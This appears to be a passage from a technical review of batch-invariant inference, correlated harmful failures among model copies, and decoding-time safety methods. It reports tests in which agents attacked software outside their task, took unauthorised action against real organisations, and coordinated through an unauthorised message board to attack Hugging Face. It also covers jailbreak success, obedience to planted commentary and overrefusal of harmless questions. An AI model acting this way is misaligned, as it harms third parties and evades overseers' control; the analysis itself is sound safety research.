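Later software reduced the slowdown from deterministic inference. SGLang is an open-source program for running language models on servers. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), SGLang's deterministic mode took 34% longer on average than its normal mode with the two faster of its three attention kernels. LMSYS still recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

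Requests in a batch share the same kernels, so one user who needs a repeatable answer slows down everyone in the batch, including those who don't. Gond and colleagues measured 931 tokens per second from SGLang with 11 ordinary requests. When one of the 11 needed determinism, the whole batch had to use the slower deterministic kernels, and the speed fell to about 415 tokens per second.

LLM-42 generates text with the fast kernels and then checks it. For each request that needs determinism, it recomputes recent tokens in blocks of fixed size, so the additions always happen in the same order. If the check produces a different token, the system discards everything from that point on and continues from the corrected text. The user sees only checked tokens. When one of the 11 requests needed determinism, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, 2% below normal speed.

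Chu and colleagues reduce the checking further by recomputing a token only when the top two logits are close. On two ordinary chat models, checking 15% to 19% of tokens was enough to make every tested answer repeatable. A model trained to imitate DeepSeek's reasoning model needed checks on about half of its tokens. Because the researchers chose the cut-off by testing, the method could still miss a flip at an unusually large gap. LLM-42 is safer here because it checks every token.

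None of these methods makes answers match across different types of GPU. Cooper and colleagues wrote kernels that fix the order of additions on any GPU and use only operations that an international standard defines to the last bit. The kernels gave identical results on three types of Nvidia GPU in every calculation tested. They cover the matrix multiplications that make up most of a model's computation, but not every step.

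### Training away near-ties

Developers could also train a model so that it has fewer near-ties. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters on school mathematics problems and added a penalty to the usual training objective:

penalty = max(0, m − (z₁ − z₂))

Here z₁ and z₂ are the top two logits, and m is the gap the researchers wanted between them. They set m to 1.5, and batching effects in this model almost never exceeded half that. The penalty is zero when the gap is at least m.

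| | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that changed with batch size | 53.8% | 38.1% |
| Flipped tokens | 197 | 128 |
| Median gap where a flip occurred | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Correct answers | 35.9% | 33.1% |

The penalty removed 35% of the flips but lowered accuracy by almost three percentage points. It didn't lower the largest gap at which a flip could happen, since training doesn't change the hardware's rounding. A system that checks near-ties would therefore need the same cut-off as before. The penalty also didn't help on programming problems, where slightly more answers changed with batch size than after ordinary fine-tuning.

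The penalty also creates a safety problem because it widens the lead of whichever token is already ahead. Suppose compliance leads refusal by 0.1 logits, so the model complies 52% of the time at temperature 1. Widening the lead to 1.5 would raise that to 82%, making the answer more repeatable but also more often harmful.

### Refusals under batching

In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Kadadekar (2026) tested whether batching can turn a refusal into compliance. Three chat models with 1 to 3 billion parameters answered the same prompts at temperature zero, with each prompt processed alone and in batches of up to 32. Some prompts tested safety, such as harmful requests and questions that invite social bias. Others tested knowledge and reasoning, as a baseline for how much batching changes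 answers unrelated to safety.

An automatic scorer found that batching changed the label on 0.51% of safety answers and 0.14% of the others. But a reviewer read 63 of these label changes and judged only 17 to be real changes in behaviour. Most of the rest were scorer errors, such as giving different labels to two refusals that were worded differently. Correcting for this gave an estimated rate of real changes of 0.16%, though that figure depends on one reviewer's judgement.

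Kadadekar then reran 55 candidate flips on one type of GPU with vLLM, another widely used server program. With standard kernels, 22 of the 55 changed label again, all of them safety prompts, but no labels or text changed with batch-invariant kernels. This is good evidence that batch-dependent arithmetic caused the changes on that system. It is weaker evidence of how many real refusals flipped, because the test counted changed labels, and the earlier review had rejected 73% of the candidates it examined.

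In a larger comparison of 15 models, flip rates on safety prompts ranged from zero to 2.39%, and the type of alignment training didn't predict which models flipped more often. The best predictor was how often batching changed a model's text, with a correlation of 0.91. Some correlation is inevitable, since a label can't normally change unless the text does. Still, comparing texts is easy and needs no judge, so it's a sensible first check.

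Across the 15 models, safety answers were no more likely to flip than other answers, which suggests that the higher rate in the first three models was specific to them. The main direction of the flips also differed between tests. In the 15-model comparison, 159 flips went from compliance to refusal and 81 went from refusal to compliance. In a separate test that varied which requests shared a batch, 28 of 31 flips were towards the unsafe answer. That test found no overall effect, but it could have missed an effect smaller than 4.7 percentage points.

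#### Why Larsen's rate is higher

At temperature zero, Larsen found flips on 7.8% of requests on average, almost 50 times Kadadekar's corrected rate. Much of the gap comes from different counting methods. Larsen recorded a flip if any of five answers got a different label, while Kadadekar compared answers in pairs. If changes are rare and independent, a set of five answers would contain a disagreement about 2.5 times as often as a pair. By Larsen's method, Kadadekar's uncorrected rate for safety prompts would then be about 1.3%, about a sixth of Larsen's figure.

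The labels probably account for much of the rest, since the 7.8% includes changes to and from partial help as well as the judge's inconsistencies. Larsen also used only harmful requests and tested larger models. Without a study that applies both methods to the same answers, it is unclear how much each difference contributes.

### Accidental differences between copies

Rounding can make copies of a model behave differently, but this protects against all of them failing at once only when the top two tokens are nearly tied. Suppose 1,000 copies use greedy decoding in the same context, and the first token decides whether they comply. If the complying token's logit is 3 higher than the refusing token's, all 1,000 comply, because rounding errors are far too small to reverse that lead. The largest gap at which Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty report a flip is 0.875, and most of the gaps were far smaller.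 At temperature 1, by contrast, about 47 of the copies would refuse.

Even near a tie, the copies don't vary independently. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty got exactly the same error statistics from batches of 16, 32 and 64, which suggests that the kernels added the numbers in the same order for all three. Copies on identical hardware at those batch sizes would probably all make the same choice. If heavy traffic moved every server from small batches to large ones, all the copies could change their choice at once. A developer who wants copies to differ would do better to give each one its own random seed and a temperature above zero.

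Rounding may matter more when a model reasons before it acts. If it changes which of two equally good phrases the model picks, it changes the context for everything that follows. Yamaguchi and colleagues found cases in which two similar opening sentences led to opposite decisions. An agent could therefore vary between runs even if its final choice is never close to a tie. This variation helps only if some of the nearby lines of reasoning end safely. If nearly all of them lead the agent to delete the file, an early change in wording only produces a different explanation for the same deletion.

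### The dispute over determinism

The case for determinism is mostly about testing. If a developer changes a model and a test result changes too, repeatable arithmetic rules out noise as the cause. A tester who finds a harmful answer can reproduce it, look for the cause and check whether a fix works. Cooper and colleagues add that banks, hospitals and law firms may need to replay an exact response for an audit.

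Determinism can also help with reinforcement learning. The program that generates answers and the program that updates the weights often calculate slightly different probabilities for the same text. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, the reward collapsed partway through training when nothing corrected for this mismatch. Training went smoothly when the two programs' results matched bit for bit, and a standard statistical correction also prevented the collapse.

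Joshi and colleagues accept that determinism is useful for debugging, regression tests and this kind of training, but they object to making it the default for deployment and evaluation. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, they distinguish bitwise determinism, which means identical output every time, from two goals they consider more important. Distributional reproducibility means the frequencies of different answers stay the same from one set of runs to another. Semantic stability means the meaning and safety of answers stay the same even if the wording varies.

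Their safety experiments compared deterministic runs with repeated sampling and reworded prompts. They report that the deterministic runs underestimated risk, because rare jailbreaks, toxic answers and policy violations appeared only in the broader tests. Angell and colleagues similarly found that greedy decoding missed most of the requests to which a model could give a harmful answer.

But this is an argument against relying on greedy decoding, which batch-invariant kernels don't require. SGLang's deterministic mode accepts a seed for each request at any temperature, so a tester can draw 10,000 varied answers with 10,000 seeds, then reproduce a harmful one by reusing its seed. Rewording prompts also works with a deterministic system. Joshi and colleagues distinguish deliberate sampling from numerical noise early in the paper, but in their experiments on language tasks they treat greedy decoding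 as the form of determinism that batch-invariant kernels promote.

Those experiments used 17 models and four tasks from GLUE, an older set of language tests. The researchers reworded the questions and divided each model's accuracy on the new versions by its accuracy on the originals. Claude's ratio was between 0.79 and 0.82 with greedy decoding, and between 0.85 and 0.91 with a majority vote over ten answers sampled at moderate temperature. The comparison is uneven because greedy decoding got only one answer. If the model output only a single letter, the majority would usually match the greedy choice, so the gain probably comes from variation in the text before the answer or from another difference in the set-up. Either way, a deterministic server could run the same vote with ten fixed seeds.

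Joshi and colleagues also warn that determinism makes an exploit reliable. With greedy decoding and batch-invariant kernels, a prompt that produces a harmful answer once will produce it every time, on every copy of the model with the same context and hardware. Sampling removes that certainty but offers little protection if the harm rate is high. An attacker whose prompt works 30% of the time has a 97% chance of success within ten attempts.

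## Whether low entropy makes harmful failures rarer but more correlated

Copies of a model can fail together without communicating. If a thousand copies read the same web page, they face nearly the same context, and the harm rate in that context determines how many of them do something harmful. With greedy decoding, either none or all of them do, ignoring small numerical differences between machines. Lower entropy therefore seems to give the developer fewer failures, but each one affects every copy.

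Whether low entropy makes harmful failures rarer but more correlated depends on how harm rates differ between contexts. Entropy here means uncertainty about whether the outcome is harmful, not about its wording.

### The correlation between two copies

Pick a context X at random, give it to two copies, and let each sample its own answer. Write m for the harm rate averaged over contexts, which is also the chance that any one copy fails. Within a particular context, the two draws are independent, so both copies fail with probability p(X)². The overall chance of a double failure is the average of p(X)², whereas unrelated failures would coincide with probability m². The difference between these two figures is the variance of p(X). Dividing it by m(1 − m), the variance of one copy's yes-or-no outcome, gives the correlation:

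ρ = Var(p(X)) / (m(1 − m))

The correlation is 0 if every context has the same harm rate, and 1 if every harm rate is either 0% or 100%. Once one copy has failed, the other fails with probability m + ρ(1 − m).

Suppose that refusal leads by 3 logits in 90% of contexts and compliance leads by 1 in the other 10%. The two-option formula gives the harm rate in each, and these figures follow:

| Temperature | Average harm rate | ρ | At least one of ten copies fails | All ten fail |
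|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.6% | 0.10 | 88% | 0.09% |
| 1 | 11.6% | 0.41 | 45% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 9.0% | 0.85 | 12% | 2.8% |
| 0 (greedy) | 10% | 1 | 10% | 10% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 more than doubles the correlation but reduces the average harm rate by less than three percentage points. It becomes much rarer for at least one of the ten copies to fail, but more than six times as common for all ten to fail together.

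The reason is that the variance of one outcome has two parts:

m(1 − m) = Var(p(X)) + average of p(X) × (1 − p(X))

The last term is the randomness that remains once the context is known. Lowering the temperature pushes every harm rate towards 0% or 100%, which shrinks that term and usually makes Var(p(X)) a larger share of the total.

The exception is a model that favours refusal in every context. If refusal leads by 3 logits in half of all contexts and by 5 in the rest, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the average harm rate from 2.7% to 0.13% and the correlation from 0.016 to 0.001. In the two-option case, low entropy produces strongly correlated failures only if the model favours the harmful option in some contexts.

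The formula also assumes that the copies share a context. If two copies share a context only a fifth of the time and otherwise have unrelated contexts, the correlation between their failures is a fifth of ρ. Copies that answer unrelated questions for different users fail independently, even at temperature zero.

A tester needs at least two runs per context to estimate ρ. Suppose a tester runs each of 1,000 contexts twice, 100 of the 2,000 runs are harmful, and both runs are harmful in 30 contexts. The average harm rate is 5% and both runs are harmful in 3% of contexts, so ρ is (0.03 − 0.0025) / 0.0475, or about 0.58.

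Even an exact value of ρ describes only pairs of copies. Suppose two models each have an average harm rate of 1%. The first has a harm rate of 10% in a tenth of contexts and zero elsewhere, while the second has a harm rate that follows the Beta distribution with α = 0.1 and β = 9.9. Both have a correlation of 0.09. But ten copies of the first model all fail in about one in 100 billion contexts, compared with about one in 7 million for the second. A developer needs the average of p(X)^k to predict how often k copies will all fail.

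### How the mix of contexts changes the result

How a lower temperature affects joint failure also depends on the mix of contexts. This table keeps the same logit gaps but changes the mix:

| Share of contexts favouring compliance | Temperature | Average harm rate | ρ | Both of two copies fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 5.4% | 0.09 | 0.76% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 1.1% | 0.69 | 0.78% |
| 1% | 0 | 1.0% | 1 | 1.0% |
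| 50% | 1 | 38.9% | 0.49 | 26.8% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 44.2% | 0.78 | 38.8% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 1 | 50% |

If 1% of contexts favour compliance, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 makes harm almost five times rarer but hardly changes the chance that two copies both fail. One copy at the lower temperature is nearly as safe as a pair at the higher one. Adding a second copy therefore reduces harm much less at the lower temperature, where there is also less harm to prevent.

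If compliance is the more likely response in half of contexts, lowering the temperature makes harm both more common and more correlated, so the developer gets no safety benefit. That proportion would be very bad for ordinary requests, but it could describe contexts that an attacker has chosen because they work.

Training, unlike temperature, can change the share of contexts that favour compliance. If safety training cuts that share from 10% to 1%, the average harm rate at temperature 1 falls from 11.6% to 5.4%, and the correlation falls from 0.41 to 0.09. So whether the low entropy that preference training and reinforcement learning often produce is good or bad depends on whether refusal or compliance gained probability.

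I know of no direct estimate of ρ for harmful answers from a real model, but Larsen's refusal tests provide indirect evidence. The models fully complied with at least 3% of requests on average at every temperature. If every request had a 3% chance of compliance each time, about 46% of requests would have produced both compliant and non-compliant answers over 20 attempts, but only 11.4% did. Compliance must therefore have been concentrated in a minority of requests, though some of this may reflect differences between models and temperatures.

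### When joint failure matters

If every failure does the same damage, the expected total damage depends only on m. A developer running 1,000 copies in the 90–10 mix should expect 116 failures per context at temperature 1 and 90 at temperature 0.5, whatever the correlation.

Correlation changes how far the actual number strays from that average. For N copies, the variance of the share that fails is:

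m(1 − m) × [ρ + (1 − ρ) / N]

Adding copies shrinks only the second term in the brackets. With 1,000 copies at temperature 1, the number of failures has a standard deviation of about 205, compared with 10 if the copies failed independently. Sampling those 1,000 copies in one shared context therefore estimates the average harm rate only as precisely as sampling about 2.4 independent copies.

More correlation between failures isn't always worse for a service that collapses when too many copies fail at once. At temperature 1, about 731 of the 1,000 copies fail in the tenth of contexts that favour compliance, and about 47 fail in the rest. At 0.5, the numbers are about 881 and 2. If the service can survive 800 failures, it practically never collapses at temperature 1 but collapses in a tenth of contexts at 0.5. If it can survive only 20, it collapses in almost every context at temperature 1 but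 in only a tenth at 0.5. If it can survive 500, it collapses in a tenth of contexts at either temperature.

Backup copies help less at lower temperatures. If three copies try a task in turn and harm occurs only when all three fail, the harm rate is 3.9% at temperature 1, 6.8% at 0.5 and 10% with greedy decoding. If the copies failed independently, with the same average harm rate as at temperature 1, all three would fail only 0.16% of the time.

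A majority vote among three copies slightly lowers the harm rate at temperature 1, from 11.6% to 8.8%, but raises it at temperature 0.5, from 9.0% to 9.6%. Like a lower temperature, voting makes the more likely option even more likely, so it increases harm in contexts where harm is already the more likely outcome.

Cross-checks are harder to model because the copy that reviews a plan has a different context from the copy that wrote it. The reviewer is given the plan and an instruction to judge it, so it may catch an error that it would have made itself. The value of the check depends on how often the reviewer approves harmful plans, which a developer has to measure separately.

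The case for low entropy is strongest when one failure is enough to do the damage. If any of ten copies can leak a password, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance of at least one leak from 45% to 12%. All ten copies leak it together more often at the lower temperature, but that does no further harm because a single leak already exposes the password.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) applies similar reasoning to banks whose agents share a foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which many products rely. It measures risk by expected shortfall, the average loss in a chosen worst fraction of cases, and shows that when agents share a model, adding more of them can't reduce this risk below a certain level. In the worst tenth of contexts in the 90–10 mix, about 73% of copies fail at temperature 1 and 88% at 0.5. If 1,000 copies failed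 independently with an average rate of 11.6%, the figure would be about 13%.

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring can't remove this floor, and that regulators should limit shared dependence on any single foundation model. Their proof that only prevention works against irreversible harm assumes that review can't intercept the irreversible action. This assumption is reasonable for a payment that nobody can recall, but it fits poorly if the payment is held for an hour awaiting approval. The monograph uses illustrative numbers, so we can't tell from it how high the floor is in practice.

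### Why consistent failures are easier to fix

Engineers need far fewer runs to check a fix for a failure that always recurs than for a rare one. If a context has a harm rate of 1%, an engineer needs about 300 runs without a failure to be reasonably confident that a fix has lowered the rate. If the model fails every time and decoding is deterministic, one run without a failure shows that the fix works in that context.

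Consistency also makes trial runs more informative. Suppose a developer shows a new document to one copy before the other 999 read it. In a context where compliance leads by 1, the trial copy fails 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5 and every time with greedy decoding. The high correlation that weakens backups helps here, because one copy's behaviour predicts that of the rest. The developer could also stay at temperature 1 and run the trial three times, which would reveal the problem 98% of the time.

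If a tester runs n randomly chosen contexts once each, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − m)^n, where m is the average harm rate. This holds however the failures are distributed across contexts. If m is 1 in 10,000, a test of 100,000 contexts will almost certainly find a failure. Running 1,000 contexts 100 times each is just as likely to find one if every context has the average rate. But if one context in 10,000 always fails and the others never do, the chance drops to 9.5%, because the 99 repeat runs of each context add no information.

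Tests of low-entropy models should therefore cover more contexts, with fewer repeats of each. This is difficult because testers may not have imagined the contexts that matter. A clear warning is also useful only if someone has time to act on it. If copies of a model encounter a dangerous context one after another, a developer can stop the rest after the first failure. The failure will be easy to explain afterwards, but the developer can't prevent it if the copies all encounter the context in the same second or if the action is irreversible.

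### Correlated errors between different models

Three studies from September and October 2026 measured how far AI systems behave alike or make the same mistakes. None varied the temperature, so they don't show how much low entropy contributes to these similarities.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested seven models as stock traders in 64 scenarios. The scenarios varied the gap between the price and the stock's true value, the recent trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. For each model, the researchers averaged five answers per scenario and subtracted a straight-line fit to the price gap. They then calculated the correlation between the remainders for each of the 21 pairs of models.

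Pairs of more capable models were more strongly correlated. Capability and whether the two models came from the same company together explained 48% or 58% of the variation in correlation between pairs, depending on the measure of capability. Coming from the same company made no significant difference. The remainder had a variance of 0.021 for a single model, and averaging over any number of such models could not reduce the variance below 0.010. By the variance formula given earlier, this implies an average correlation of about 0.48.

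The figure is probably too high for individual trades, because averaging five answers removes most of the random sampling variation that makes one trade differ from the next. The 21 pairs also come from only seven models, so they are weaker evidence of a link with capability than 21 independent pairs would be. The remainder includes sensible reactions to things other than the price gap, so, as Ross and colleagues acknowledge, it isn't necessarily error.

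Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked at wrong answers directly. They compared 38 different models, or 703 pairs, on ten benchmarks, with five answers per model to each question. Among pairings of answers in which at least one was wrong, they counted how often both models gave the same wrong answer, then corrected for chance:

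κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

If two models give the same wrong answer in 30% of such pairings and chance would produce 18%, κ is 0.15. Correcting for chance matters because some questions have one plausible wrong answer that almost every model tends to give.

Tieman and Markou wanted to know which pairs would fail together, so they measured how similarly the models wrote. A compression program saves space by exploiting patterns, so two texts with patterns in common take up less space when compressed together:

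distance = (C(xy) − smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / (larger of C(x) and C(y))

C is the compressed length, and xy is the two texts joined end to end. If each text compresses to 100 bytes and the joined text to 150, the distance is 0.5. The researchers computed this distance for answers to 100 open-ended requests from the *Artificial Hivemind* collection. They then used copies of the answers with shuffled bytes to remove the part of the distance that came only from which characters the answers contained.

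κ fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. When the pairs were sorted instead by embedding similarity, which measures closeness in meaning, κ was almost the same at both ends (0.141 and 0.139). So embedding similarity, the main measure in *Artificial Hivemind*, was a poor guide to which models would make the same mistakes.

Models further apart in compression distance tended to share fewer errors, but the association was modest. After controlling for capability and similarity of meaning, the rank correlation was −0.216, with a 95% interval from −0.309 to −0.122. It was negative on all ten benchmarks, but clearly different from zero on only four. Tieman and Markou didn't test whether a team of models chosen for their differences is more reliable. Even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance would produce, so using different models reduces shared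 errors but doesn't eliminate them.

### Correlated behaviour among copies of one model

Ross and colleagues explain why copies of one model should be more alike than different models are. They divide the variance of an agent's remainder into a part shared by all agents in the same environment, a part shared only by copies of the same model, and a part specific to the individual agent. If these make up 20%, 30% and 50% of the total, two copies of one model have a correlation of 0.5 and two different models have a correlation of 0.2. Mixing models removes only the second part. A higher temperature should enlarge the individual part, though the study doesn't test this.

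Each simulated market had one stock, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Traders running on copies of a single model gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. When the information was accurate, the copies agreed on the right answer, so adding more of them reduced pricing errors for all three models tested.

The researchers then added eight comments to every agent's context in every round, all claiming that the displayed estimate of the stock's value was 25% to 30% too high. When every trader was a copy of the model, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times its level with random traders alone. The share of orders that moved the price in the right direction fell from 100% with mixed commentary to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

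A shared context doesn't guarantee fully correlated errors, though Ross and colleagues describe these errors that way because every agent read the same commentary. An accuracy of 54% could mean that the copies split almost evenly in each round, or that they all traded correctly in some rounds and wrongly in others. The price suggests that the errors were at least partly shared, since independent errors would have tended to cancel out. But the researchers didn't report how often copies made the same wrong trade in the same round, or vary the number of agents to test whether the floor remains. The commentary also instructed the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so part of the effect may be obedience rather than poor judgement.

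In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) studied teams of AI agents that share their work. In most set-ups, every agent was a copy of the same model with a different role. For 280 security-related programming tasks, one copy wrote code and four others reviewed it for security, correctness, efficiency and readability. The writer revised the code after each of five rounds, and the researchers repeated every experiment with ten random seeds.

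Teamwork reduced the overall rate of security flaws by up to half. But a few kinds of flaw, such as unsafe web redirects, became more common over the rounds in code that the reviewers considered ready to use. The same kinds recurred across models from different developers. This is close to failures becoming rarer but more correlated, but the reviewers also became more lenient, so some flaws may have become more common in approved code partly because the reviewers approved more code.

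Trying different seeds didn't solve the problem. A new seed draws another answer from the same distribution, so if 30% of the programs written for a task contain a certain flaw, each new program has the same 30% chance of containing it. Extra samples help only if someone can pick out the safer ones. Mixing three models as writers and reviewers didn't solve the problem either, which fits Tieman and Markou's finding that even dissimilar models share errors.

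Communication also contributed to the agreement. In a simulated hiring panel, Ganesh and colleagues gave one agent biased instructions for two rounds, then removed the instructions. The other agents had adopted the bias by then and kept it. The variance between the agents' scores also fell over the rounds, in most set-ups to about half its original value or less. The formula for ρ doesn't cover this kind of correlation, because it assumes that copies sharing a context sample independently.

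### Harm rates from tests and incidents in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation before its release. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model completed attacks on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity, and the models may have noticed that the environment was simulated.

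An average of 29.2% could come from independent failures or from perfectly correlated ones. If every scenario had that rate, two copies in the same scenario would both complete an attack 8.5% of the time. If the model always completed an attack in some scenarios and never in others, both copies would do so 29.2% of the time. The rate seems to depend on the context, since Astra completed attacks only occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope explicitly.

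A different test reversed the order of the two newer models. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that a simulation of 54,218 tasks produced 34 serious warnings for Astra, or about 0.06% of tasks, and 73 for Sol. The two tests counted different things, so the gap between 29.2% and 0.06% doesn't measure how much the harm rate varies, but it does show that a harm rate means little without a description of the contexts in which it was measured.

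Pooling results across models can also hide how often one of them fails. In July, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times in simulated networks. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in ten of those runs. The pooled rate is 8.2%, but Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for most of the ten and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest. If each model had an equal share of the runs, Mythos 5 took such action in at least a third of its own.

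A model may succeed in nearly every run of a task or in almost none. In a later AISI test of whether models could break into a simulated company network, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). Succeeding in 12 out of 12 runs implies a true success rate above 78%, with 95% confidence. Because the task was to break in, these results measure ability rather than any tendency to do harm. But if copies of such a model all received the same malicious instruction and none refused, nearly all would probably succeed.

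The largest case of joint failure so far is the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board during security tests, and that about 700 of them (58%) joined the attack. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so the attackers were at most a few per cent of them. Neither percentage is the harm rate for a single context, because the agents had different tasks and ran on more than one model.

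The agents weren't independent samples either. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and one agent assigned work to hundreds of others. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR traced the work of nine to that agent's assignments. Each message became part of the next agent's context, so one agent's decision to attack could make others more likely to join. But a passage quoted in an online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* describes an agent that recognised the activity as malicious and declined to take part.

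## Changing token probabilities during generation to prevent harm

A developer can lower a context's harm rate during generation by making tokens that lead to harm less likely. Suppose the next token determines whether a model complies with a dangerous request, and the probability of compliance is 30%. The odds of compliance are then 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. A penalty that divides those odds by 20 lowers them to 0.021, which is a probability of 2.1%. At temperature 1, this means subtracting about 3 from the compliance token's logit.

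With the penalty, about 21 of 1,000 copies in that context would comply, instead of 300. Someone who draws ten samples would still have a 19% chance of getting at least one compliant answer, down from 97%. The penalty has less effect when compliance is almost certain, lowering a probability of 99% only to 83%.

The main difficulty is choosing which tokens to penalise. A decoder can compare the model's token probabilities with those of a second model trained to refuse, or use a classifier that estimates whether a partial answer will end up harmful. It can also generate text without penalising any tokens and then discard whatever turns out to be harmful.

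### Mixing in a safety-tuned model

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, compared a model with an "expert", a copy of it with extra training in refusing. The training data consisted of the model's own refusals of 36 harmful requests. At each step, the decoder goes down both models' lists of likely tokens until at least five tokens appear on both. It then gives each shared token a new score:

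score = p + α × (p_expert − p)

Here p is the token's probability in the original model and p_expert its probability in the expert. With α = 1, the score would equal the expert's probability. Xu and colleagues used α = 3, which moves the score well past that probability. If the original model complies 90% of the time and the expert 20%, compliance scores 0.9 + 3 × (0.2 − 0.9) = −1.2 and refusal scores 2.2, so the decoder selects the refusal.

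The same arithmetic can also make refusal less likely. If a harmful request gets the expert to comply 95% of the time, compliance scores 1.05 and refusal −0.05, so the combined model never refuses, even though the original model would have refused one time in ten.

Xu and colleagues applied the rule only to the first two tokens, which usually determine whether a model refuses, so time per token rose by only 3% for Llama 2 and 7% for Vicuna, an open chat model from 2023. One type of attack that had always worked on Vicuna stopped working. But in 31 of 250 answers, the model refused at first and complied later, after the decoder had stopped intervening. The study's attack success rate counted any answer containing a stock refusal phrase as safe, so it would have missed these cases. GPT-4's separate ratings of harm were less prone to this error.

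SafeDecoding also makes models refuse too much. In *Root Defence Strategies*, Zeng, Shang and colleagues (2024) tested it on harmless XSTest questions that sound dangerous. Refusals rose from 4% to 64% for Vicuna 7B and from 12% to 64% for Llama 3. In their set-up, it also made Vicuna 23% slower, a much larger slowdown than Xu and colleagues had measured.

Similar contrasts can reduce refusals instead. Self-Contrastive Decoding compares a model's predictions with and without a prompt that stresses safety, then removes some of the excess caution. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *RISA* that the method cut Qwen2.5 3B's refusals of harmless but sensitive requests from 26% to 7%. It also raised the share of unsafe answers to harmful requests from HarmBench from 20% to 32%.

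### Scoring partial answers

A classifier can look further ahead than the next token. Let V be the probability that the finished answer will be harmless, given the context and the text so far. Controlled decoding, which *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) credits to Mudgal and colleagues (2023), trains a model to score partial answers and uses the scores to reweight each possible next token:

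new probability ∝ p × exp(λ × V)

In the opening example, suppose V is 0.95 after a refusing token and 0.05 after a complying one. A λ of 3.33 then divides the odds of compliance by 20. The formula has the same form as the optimum of preference training, and neither reduces a probability to exactly zero.

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) replaces the reweighting with a cut-off, c. The decoder draws a candidate token, estimates V with that token added, and accepts the token if V is at least c. Otherwise it tries another candidate. If every candidate in a batch fails, it takes the one with the highest V.

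If the estimates of V were perfect, any cut-off above zero would prevent harmful answers as long as an acceptable token was available, because V is zero for a finished harmful answer. The harm that gets through therefore comes from classifier errors or from the fallback.

A filter can also disturb answers that would have turned out fine. Einbinder and colleagues prove a limit on how often this happens, again assuming perfect estimates. Suppose every prompt gets a harmless answer 90% of the time, so the odds of harm start at 1/9. Among answers that end harmlessly, the average of these odds stays at 1/9 as the text grows. A positive quantity with that average can't often become large, which gives:

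share of harmless answers disturbed ≤ (1/9) × c / (1 − c)

The limit is 11% for a cut-off of 0.5 and 1.2% for a cut-off of 0.1. Real estimates contain errors, so the researchers use a separate set of harmless answers to choose a cut-off that keeps the share disturbed below a target.

They then compared harm rates on three public sets of prompts:

| Prompts | No intervention | Controlled decoding | Value filter |
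|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 16% | 9.5% | 6.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 24% | 20.5% | 6.5% |
| BeaverTails | 14% | 11.5% | 7.5% |

The settings in this comparison favored the filter. Its targets allowed it to disturb up to 45%, 85% and 65% of harmless answers on the three sets, while controlled decoding ran at λ = 0.2, the weakest setting tested, which can change the odds between two tokens by a factor of at most 1.22 per step. Einbinder and colleagues chose these settings to match a constraint in their theory. In their fairer comparison, over a wider range of settings, the filter kept answers closer to the original model's at a given level of safety, and its trade-off between safety and helpfulness was about as good as the other methods' and sometimes better.

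Zeng and colleagues use a blunter rule in *Root Defence Strategies*. The decoder takes the k most likely tokens, scores each with a small classifier and always picks the one rated safest. On one set of harmful requests, this cut Vicuna 7B's compliance rate from 89% to 16%, compared with 21% for SafeDecoding, and the model refused none of the harmless XSTest questions. The rule can't help if all k candidates lead to harm. The researchers drew five answers per request, but the rule as they describe it has no random step, so the extra answers are of little use for detecting rare failures.

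Scoring several candidates at every step takes a lot of computation, and it cut Vicuna's speed from 42 tokens per second to 21. Zeng and colleagues raised the speed to 73 by adding a small network that predicts the model's internal state for each candidate. Related shortcuts can also speed up a model with no defence, so comparing 73 with the original 42 understates how much the defence slows generation. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes a 2025 method called FaRMA, which reduces computation by calling the scoring model less often.

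### Discarding a partial answer

A harmful answer may be easier to recognise after a few words than to predict beforehand. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained models to produce a special reset token when their answer becomes unsafe. The model then starts again with the discarded text still in its context, and the user sees only what follows the reset.

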